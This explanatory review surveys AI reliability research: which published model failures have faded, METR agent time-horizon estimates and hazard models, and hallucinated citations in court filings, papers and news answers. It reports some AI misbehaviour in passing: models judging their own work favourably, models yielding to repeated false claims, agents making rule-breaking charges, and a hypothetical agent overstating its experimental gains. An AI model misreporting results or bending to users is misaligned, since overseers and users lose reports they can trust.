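The strengthened findings show that some faults don't shrink as models improve. Models used as judges increasingly prefer their own output, which is a particular problem for systems in which a model checks work that it or a closely related model produced. A model asked for a random number may also return the same few numbers far too often, although any computer can generate better ones. Gains in general ability haven't removed this fault, perhaps because training a model to give one good answer makes its answers less varied.

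### Fabricated references

The expired findings include one about fabricated citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, though some models still produced them. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, writes that the rate in the leading models is at or approaching zero.

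Most fake references have disappeared, which supports Kalai and Vempala, who found no statistical reason for models to invent them. Since the newer systems are also language models, the change is also strong evidence that this kind of hallucination is not inherent to language models.

The test is easier than much real work. Walters and Wilder checked mainly whether a cited work existed. A real paper may still not support the claim that cites it, and in HalluHard, models that could search made this error far more often than they gave a bad reference. In a literature review, the model can also choose which papers to cite, so it can stay with famous ones. It can't do that when someone needs a source for a particular obscure claim. Courts still receive filings that contain fabricated citations.

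### Published failures that are already old

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) helps explain why expired findings keep circulating. Across 1,845 publications that compared or evaluated language models, the median tested model was 474 days old at publication, or nearly 16 months. That is about as long as an expired finding lasts on average. Of the publications from 2026, 68.7% tested a model at least a year old.

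Turner gives the example of an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper that found doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The study may be sound, but a reader who applies its findings to current systems will overestimate how brittle they are.

Old studies can also mislead because researchers notice and cite dramatic results more than dull ones, and dramatic results are more likely to partly reflect luck or an unusually weak model. Some of the 50 effects would probably have shrunk in a repeat test even if models had not changed. Chance alone could hardly explain a drop in fake references from 55% to near zero, but it makes the smaller declines harder to interpret.

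### Small changes to a problem

A model that has learned a method should still be able to solve a problem when its details change. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning school mathematics problems into templates and generating versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers. Adding one clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem about picking kiwis, the added clause described five of the fruit as smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

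The results suggested that models of that time relied partly on matching familiar patterns. Google DeepMind's 2026 families of questions test for the same weakness by changing objects and layout as well as wording. A model that had learned only one version of each question would do badly on the other three, so it could not pass 92.4% of families. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the best current models are clearly much less sensitive to small changes than those Mirzadeh and colleagues tested.

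Another way to test a model is to keep the facts the same and add pressure from the user. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment on seven models in which the user repeated the same false statement many times. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the falsehood. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

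This can be consistent with the verdict that models no longer drop right answers when challenged, because an effect classed as expired can retain up to a fifth of its original strength, and individual models can do much worse than the trend. Repeated pressure is also a harsher test than a single challenge. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving way at each turn has an 18% chance of giving way at least once in 20 turns.

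### Learning the skill or learning the example

A published failure can disappear because models have acquired the general skill or because developers have trained them on the known examples. "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became so famous that a model could learn the answer without learning to count letters. Queen and Zou reused the original papers' set-ups, and many of the models they tested came out after those papers. Their results alone therefore can't rule out training on the examples, especially since developers are most likely to know about widely cited failures.

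Several facts suggest that models have improved more generally. The expired findings range from arithmetic in other bases to a higher rate of non-answers in Arabic than in English, and fixing so many faults one example at a time would take a lot of work. The fault that faded within six weeks of publication left too little time for a developer to easily build a new model in response. Newly written questions are stronger evidence. *TheoPhysEval* used unpublished problems, and Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions about skills in which models had publicly failed. Scores of 96–98% on those questions can't come from memorised answers.

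Training on known types of failure can also produce a general skill. After seeing the strawberry example, a developer might generate a million letter-counting problems, and the resulting model would count letters in words that weren't in those problems. It might still fail to count mugs in a photograph. This kind of repair works well when people can name the skill in advance, but less well for the long tail, where each weakness may affect so few users that nobody reports it.

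To collect more failures, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Developers will be able to train on whatever the contest makes public.

Google DeepMind released only about 20% of the exam's questions, or roughly 110, which makes it possible to detect narrow repairs. If later models improve equally on the public and private questions, they have probably learned something general about the skills being tested. A much larger gain on the public questions would suggest that they had learned those particular examples.

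## Tests of agents on long and unusual tasks

Models that nearly always get a single question right in Humanity's First Exam often miss at least one when they have to answer every variant repeatedly. Agents work through far longer sequences. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued since 2023 that this is a basic flaw of models that produce text one token at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of leaving the path to a right answer, and nothing brings the model back, the chance that *n* steps all stay on the path is

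(1 − *e*)ⁿ

At 99% success per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent never recovers from an error. An agent that misspells a function name can see the error message and correct it, as a programmer would. If an agent repairs 95% of its errors, the chance of a fatal one falls from 1% per step to 0.05%, and a 100-step task succeeds 95% of the time, but a 1,000-step task succeeds only 61% of the time. Repairing 95% of errors lets an agent take 20 times as many steps at the same success rate, so as tasks keep getting longer, agents must either repair a larger share of their errors or make fewer. How much compounding and repair matter in practice depends on whether errors are independent and how often agents recover from them.

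### Long chains of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested only the ability to carry out a long plan. They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models just had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

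Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that a step can become harder just because the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, 100 chains of arithmetic. In each chain, the model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the result and the next entries. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version (87%) but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%). With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

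In LeCun's formula, the first 24 steps have the same chance of success whatever comes after them. These models therefore did worse on long tasks than compounding alone would predict. Zhao traced the largest part of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to its level on short tasks.

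In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this kind of splitting down to single moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each fresh call to a model proposed one move from the current position and a stated strategy, without a long history. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and kept calling the model until one move led by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

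The arithmetic of such voting is very favourable. Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one tempting wrong move. If the system waits until one move leads by *k* votes, it picks the wrong one with probability

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, so a million moves would all be right about 99% of the time. A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, but voting makes an error less likely at each step, and only a few more votes per step are needed to make up for a much longer task.

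This result disproves the claim that a system built on language models must fail on long tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work. The strategy was known in advance, each move had one right answer, and mistakes were mostly random, so another attempt was likely to correct them. Voting would not help with a step the model gets wrong every time. Nobody has a method for dividing a lawsuit or a search for a software fault into a million such steps, and deciding how to divide it may be the hard part.

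### Half-lives

Most evidence about longer agent tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The agent itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

METR estimates the horizon from over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a falling curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

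Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of this curve. It uses the hazard from survival analysis, which here means an agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. If the hazard is the same for every minute of human working time, the agent's success rate decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

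This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps, except that the hazard already allows for any errors the agent repairs. It also shows how much shorter tasks must be if users need more than even odds. The horizon for a success rate *p* is

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Example: 50% horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
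| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

Under the model, an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by continuing for another day. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. Ord took the model's rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

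People seemed to do better than agents on long tasks. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, which is higher than it would be if the hazard, the chance of failing at each moment, were constant. Ord warned that this could be an illusion caused by grouping strong and weak performers together. The weak ones fail early, so the group's hazard falls even if each person's stays constant.

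### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

The 80% horizon is usually shorter than Ord's model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas a constant hazard implies a ratio of about three. The gap has been much larger for some later models. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour, a ratio of nearly 14. That 50% figure was very uncertain. METR (2026) later corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, but this lowered them by only up to 20%, which is not enough to bring the ratio near three.

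A more flexible model adds a second number, κ, to the survival curve:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton (2026) found κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

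A falling hazard is bad for anyone who needs reliability, even though it suggests that an agent that has survived the first hour is on the right track. It implies better results than Ord's model on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and worse results on shorter ones. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth in Ord's model.

The curve, however, can't show how the hazard changes within a task. Zhao proves a general version of Ord's warning about mixed groups. Suppose that, among tasks of any given length, an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of them and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the second hour is almost free of risk, although the hazard is constant within every task.

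Repeated runs provide the missing information. In this example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 46% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. The two rates are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task, however much it varies between tasks, because two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If two one-hour runs both succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, the hazard must rise with length.

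Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls. The main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and excluded those with estimated times, there was no longer evidence of a rising hazard for any of the ten.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, an assumption that failed in Zhao's own experiment with chains of arithmetic. A long software task may require understanding more code from the start, which would make the risk appear to rise during the task. METR recorded only whether an agent finished, so its data can't show whether the risk rose during long tasks or was higher from the start. Benchmark designers could distinguish the two by also recording whether each run is still correct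 at a fixed checkpoint.

For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the more urgent uncertainty is how short a task must be for the agent to complete it reliably. Ord's 99% horizon is 1/70 of the 50% horizon. If METR's own type of curve continued down to that level, the 99% horizon would be between 1/100 and about 1/380 of the 50% horizon, given the four-to-six-fold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the original paper. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation.

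### Horizons in late 2026

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

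Any permanent limit on how long agents can work is therefore well beyond the task lengths that compounding errors seemed to rule out a few years ago. In the spring of 2025, the best model in METR's data had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Reaching 40 hours took more than five doublings, which under the constant-hazard model means the hazard per minute of human work fell about fortyfold.

The faster pace also changes how soon Ord's model predicts high reliability. In the model, each additional nine of reliability cuts the horizon to a tenth, and the horizon needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. That takes about two years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, and about one year at 3.6 months. If the trend continues, each nine would arrive after a predictable delay, and the error rate would have no floor. Even at the faster pace, agents would need nearly two years to reach 99% on a task they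 can do half the time today.

The newest figures are less certain than the older ones. In January 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that its test suite had few tasks that were still hard for the latest models, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. Timing people on longer tasks costs more, so there tend to be fewer of these tasks, and a few successes can change the estimate a lot.

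Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid gain within the flat range may look like a breakthrough.

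### The same task, several times

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might complete half of all two-hour tasks every time, or every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

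These thirds need different remedies. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate was 50%, and succeeding every time on those tasks would raise it to 67%. The remaining third required new abilities, unless the tasks were faulty. Six runs can't sort tasks into these groups exactly, since an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has only a 53% chance of succeeding in all six.

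In METR's data, an agent's runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that all the runs had the same outcome for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Requiring four successes in a row therefore shortens the horizon less than it otherwise would. According to another analysis Zhao cites, the horizon for a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas Ord's model would make it four times shorter.

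Early customer-service agents were much less consistent. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, agents based on GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks, and their pass^8 on the online-shop tasks was below 25%. The most detailed study of agent reliability so far examined whether newer agents have become more consistent or only more successful on average.

### Twelve measures of reliability

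Rabanser and colleagues turned their four dimensions of reliability into 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions and resource use over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success (three metrics) |
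| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

The version of the paper accepted at ICML 2026 covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. This version also corrects an error in how an earlier draft calculated outcome consistency.

Each agent attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on tasks involving web browsing and file handling. The researchers ran every task five times, turning off randomness in the model's output where the model allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

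Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The averages conceal large differences between the dimensions:

- Calibration improved noticeably, as did compliance with rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the request.
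- Outcomes remained inconsistent. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but to carry them out in a different order.
- On GAIA, agents got no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some recent ones got worse.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

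The consistency finding is less damning than it first appears, because of how the score works. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that never succeeds gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. If an old agent fails a task in all five runs and a new one succeeds in three, the score drops from 1 to 0.04, although the new agent is more useful. The score returns to 1 when a later agent succeeds every time. Agents that are just learning to do many tasks can therefore improve quickly without becoming more consistent by this measure. Consistency must eventually rise if success rates keep improving, since an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on each task scores 0.92.

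This objection doesn't apply to the rewording tests. They compare an agent's accuracy on reworded requests with its accuracy on the originals, so learning to do more tasks shouldn't lower an agent's score. Sensitivity to wording is also a clearer case of brittleness, because the agent can do the same task when the request is worded differently.

Two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. With 26 tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. The models are also at least one generation behind those of late 2026. The results are good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically keep up with ability over a two-year period, but they can't show that reliability has stopped improving.

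### Faults in the test and in the software around the model

Some apparent brittleness comes from faults in the benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found wrong official answers, ambiguous instructions or similar faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. On the full set, an agent that did the right thing could be marked as failing, which would also make it appear overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy substantially and improved predictability and safety for almost every agent. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, so faulty tasks can't explain most of the variation between runs.

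Other failures come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, passes messages, and enforces limits on time and tokens. A model may have the right answer but run out of tokens before giving it, or give it in a format that the scoring program can't read. In Zhao's experiment with gpt-oss-20b, 69 of the 800 runs on the longest chains produced no readable answer, and 21 of those had reached the token limit. Zhao counted all 69 as failures. If they were counted as successes, the measured effect of length would fall from 31.5 points to no less than 22.8, so harness faults could explain at most about a quarter of it.

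METR tries several harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before it tests a model. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, and often has to restart runs because equipment broke or a task needed fixing. Without these checks, a low score is hard to interpret. Repeating a run can reveal random breakdowns, but it can't reveal that a task is impossible because a file is missing, since every agent will fail that task every time.

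When the harness fails, users see the product fail, so the fault counts against the system even if the model made no error. But it is poor evidence for a limit of the technology, because ordinary programming can fix it.

### Work without a known method

Most of these tasks resemble work that many people have done before. Agents do worse when a task is unusual or when success is hard to check. METR's original study found that agents struggled in "messier" environments, which gave little feedback or required them to look for information that nobody had pointed out.

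When an agent's success is hard to check, false statements in its report are also hard to catch. Suppose an agent tries to invent a training method and reports a large gain that its experiments did not show. A manager who had only the report would have to repeat some of the experiments to learn that the method barely works. The failed attempt wastes only the experiments, but the overstated report could lead someone to build on the method.

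METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have made the fastest progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and training can reward correct ones. There is no similar way to check quickly whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

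These results rest on a handful of tasks, and human researchers also produce many evaluations that nobody finds useful. But the results show that a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From test tasks to real work

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. The people who set the reference times had as little background knowledge as the agent, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

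Company data suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

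In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks and compared them with the same models' horizons inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the internal horizons at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark horizons are estimated from other estimates, and some real requests are vague or impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% at any length, so even a very able agent would have an 80% horizon close to zero. But impossible tasks can't easily explain why the success rate depends so much on the type of work. Someone planning to rely on an agent would learn more from testing it on their own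 tasks than from a published horizon.

Rare conditions are even harder to test. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests. Repeating the 26 airline tasks 115 times each would produce almost that many runs but cover only 26 situations.

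More runs also can't show how an agent handles conditions that the simulation never produces. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, renamed fields and reworded requests, but they acknowledge that these are only some of the changes an agent meets in practice. An airline's agent might face a customer who has changed their name since booking, on a flight that the airline has moved to another airport, while the database is halfway through an upgrade. A designer could add any one of these uncommon conditions to a test, but there are too many combinations to list, and nobody knows how often each occurs until the agent is in use.

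## Observations of systems in use

Observing real use is the most direct way to learn how errors affect people, but few available records include the total number of answers the systems gave.

### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research on an injury claim against the airline Avianca and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

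Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in April 2025, collects decisions like this one from around the world. A case qualifies if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. Most entries involve fake citations, and others involve false quotations or misrepresented real cases.

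*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that Charlotin's database of these hallucinations had 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. That is more than three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported eleven months earlier. But the number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

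The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many cases months after the decision. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. Only 59 late additions would bring the third quarter level with the second. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, a much steeper fall, but Charlotin has also had the least time to find cases from that quarter.

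In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases of AI-hallucinated citations. It grew from 76 cases on September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 on October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). An increase of nearly a third in eight weeks doesn't suggest that the problem is disappearing, though some of the additions may be older cases.

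Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. On October 12, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in the database, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers had risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

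None of these counts is an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rough denominator of about 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. The 955 US hallucinations documented at the time amounted to about one per 41,000 cases. But that total includes cases in which nobody used AI, and only hallucinations that a court caught and wrote about were counted.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Those 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings. If people used AI to find citations for 1% of them, or two million, the documented rate would be about one in 2,100 AI-assisted filings. If courts also caught only one bad filing in ten, the true rate would be about one in 210. Nobody knows what share of filings use AI this way or what share of the bad ones courts catch. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

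### Why the cases grew while models improved

Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references, yet courts have recorded far more invented references in 2026 than in 2023. Both can be true, because the number of fake references depends on how often a model invents them and how many references people take from it. If people take 100 references from a model that invents 55% of them, 55 are fake. If they take 10,000 from a later model that invents only 1%, 100 are fake.

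Many people also don't use the newest models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercially available models and found that switching to a newer model helped with some providers but not others. The court data usually don't identify the model at fault. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was the tool named most often, but about 30 to 40 entries named products sold specifically to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reported that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots.

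Detection has probably improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases, and Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. A citation that nobody would have questioned in early 2023 may now end up in the database. Decisions also lag behind filings, so a decision from this autumn may concern a brief written with a model that has since been replaced.

These explanations all fit the evidence, but the database can't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require knowing which model and version produced each fake citation, and how many genuine citations the same model supplied.

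The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. HalluHard found a similar pattern when models could search the web. Courts probably miss more of these errors than invented cases, because a clerk can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support an argument.

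### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers, unlike court records, provide a known number of references to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before journal publication) and a sample of journal articles from the archive PubMed Central.

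They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, removed references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references never find a match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as fake. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots became popular, and attributed the excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess had reached:

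| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. The estimate does not identify which references are fake, and something other than AI could have increased the unmatched share. But fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which makes AI the most likely cause.

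The percentages are shares of all references, including those that authors found without AI. If models had supplied a tenth of the references in arXiv papers, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that about 3.9% of the model-supplied references were fake. Even that figure would cover only the references that authors kept. If someone asks a model for ten papers and deletes two that don't exist, those two aren't counted.

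Most affected papers contained only a few fake references among many real ones. This suggests that more of the fake references come from careless checking by many authors than from a small number of wholly fabricated papers. Affected papers also tended to come from authors who had published less, and who may therefore have been less likely to recognise a title as fake.

Checks after submission caught few of the fake references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, although moderators don't set out to check references. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Software can easily check whether a title exists, so these errors persist mainly because few people run the check.

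*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that a simple filter, keeping only references named by at least three models, raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy here than in the multiple-choice tests of correlated errors, because there are so many possible titles that models will rarely invent the same one.

The data end in August 2025, before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested. Hallucinated references in published work were still increasing then, but the data can't show whether the increase has continued.

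### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised an audit of four AI assistants in late May and early June 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the assistants and rated the answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem.

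| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| **All four** | **45%** | **31%** |

Not all these problems were hallucinations, since an answer could fail for leaving out context or giving no sources even if everything in it was true. Twenty percent of answers had a significant accuracy problem. Gemini also had a large effect on the headline figure, since the other three assistants averaged about 34%.

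When a Radio France journalist asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini in its answer presented a satirical radio segment as a factual source, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The questions came from real audiences, but the journalists added an instruction to use their own organisation's material where possible. Few ordinary users would add such an instruction. Because of it, relying on another reliable newspaper might be counted as a sourcing problem in the audit, even if the answer would be fine for a reader.

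Error rates also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing as rescuers found more victims, so an article could be out of date within two days, while the number of host countries stayed the same.

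The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. Refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5% of questions across the whole study, so the assistants didn't improve by declining more questions.

Audits in 2026 used different questions, so their results can't be added to that trend. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff reviewed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent from one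 day to the next.

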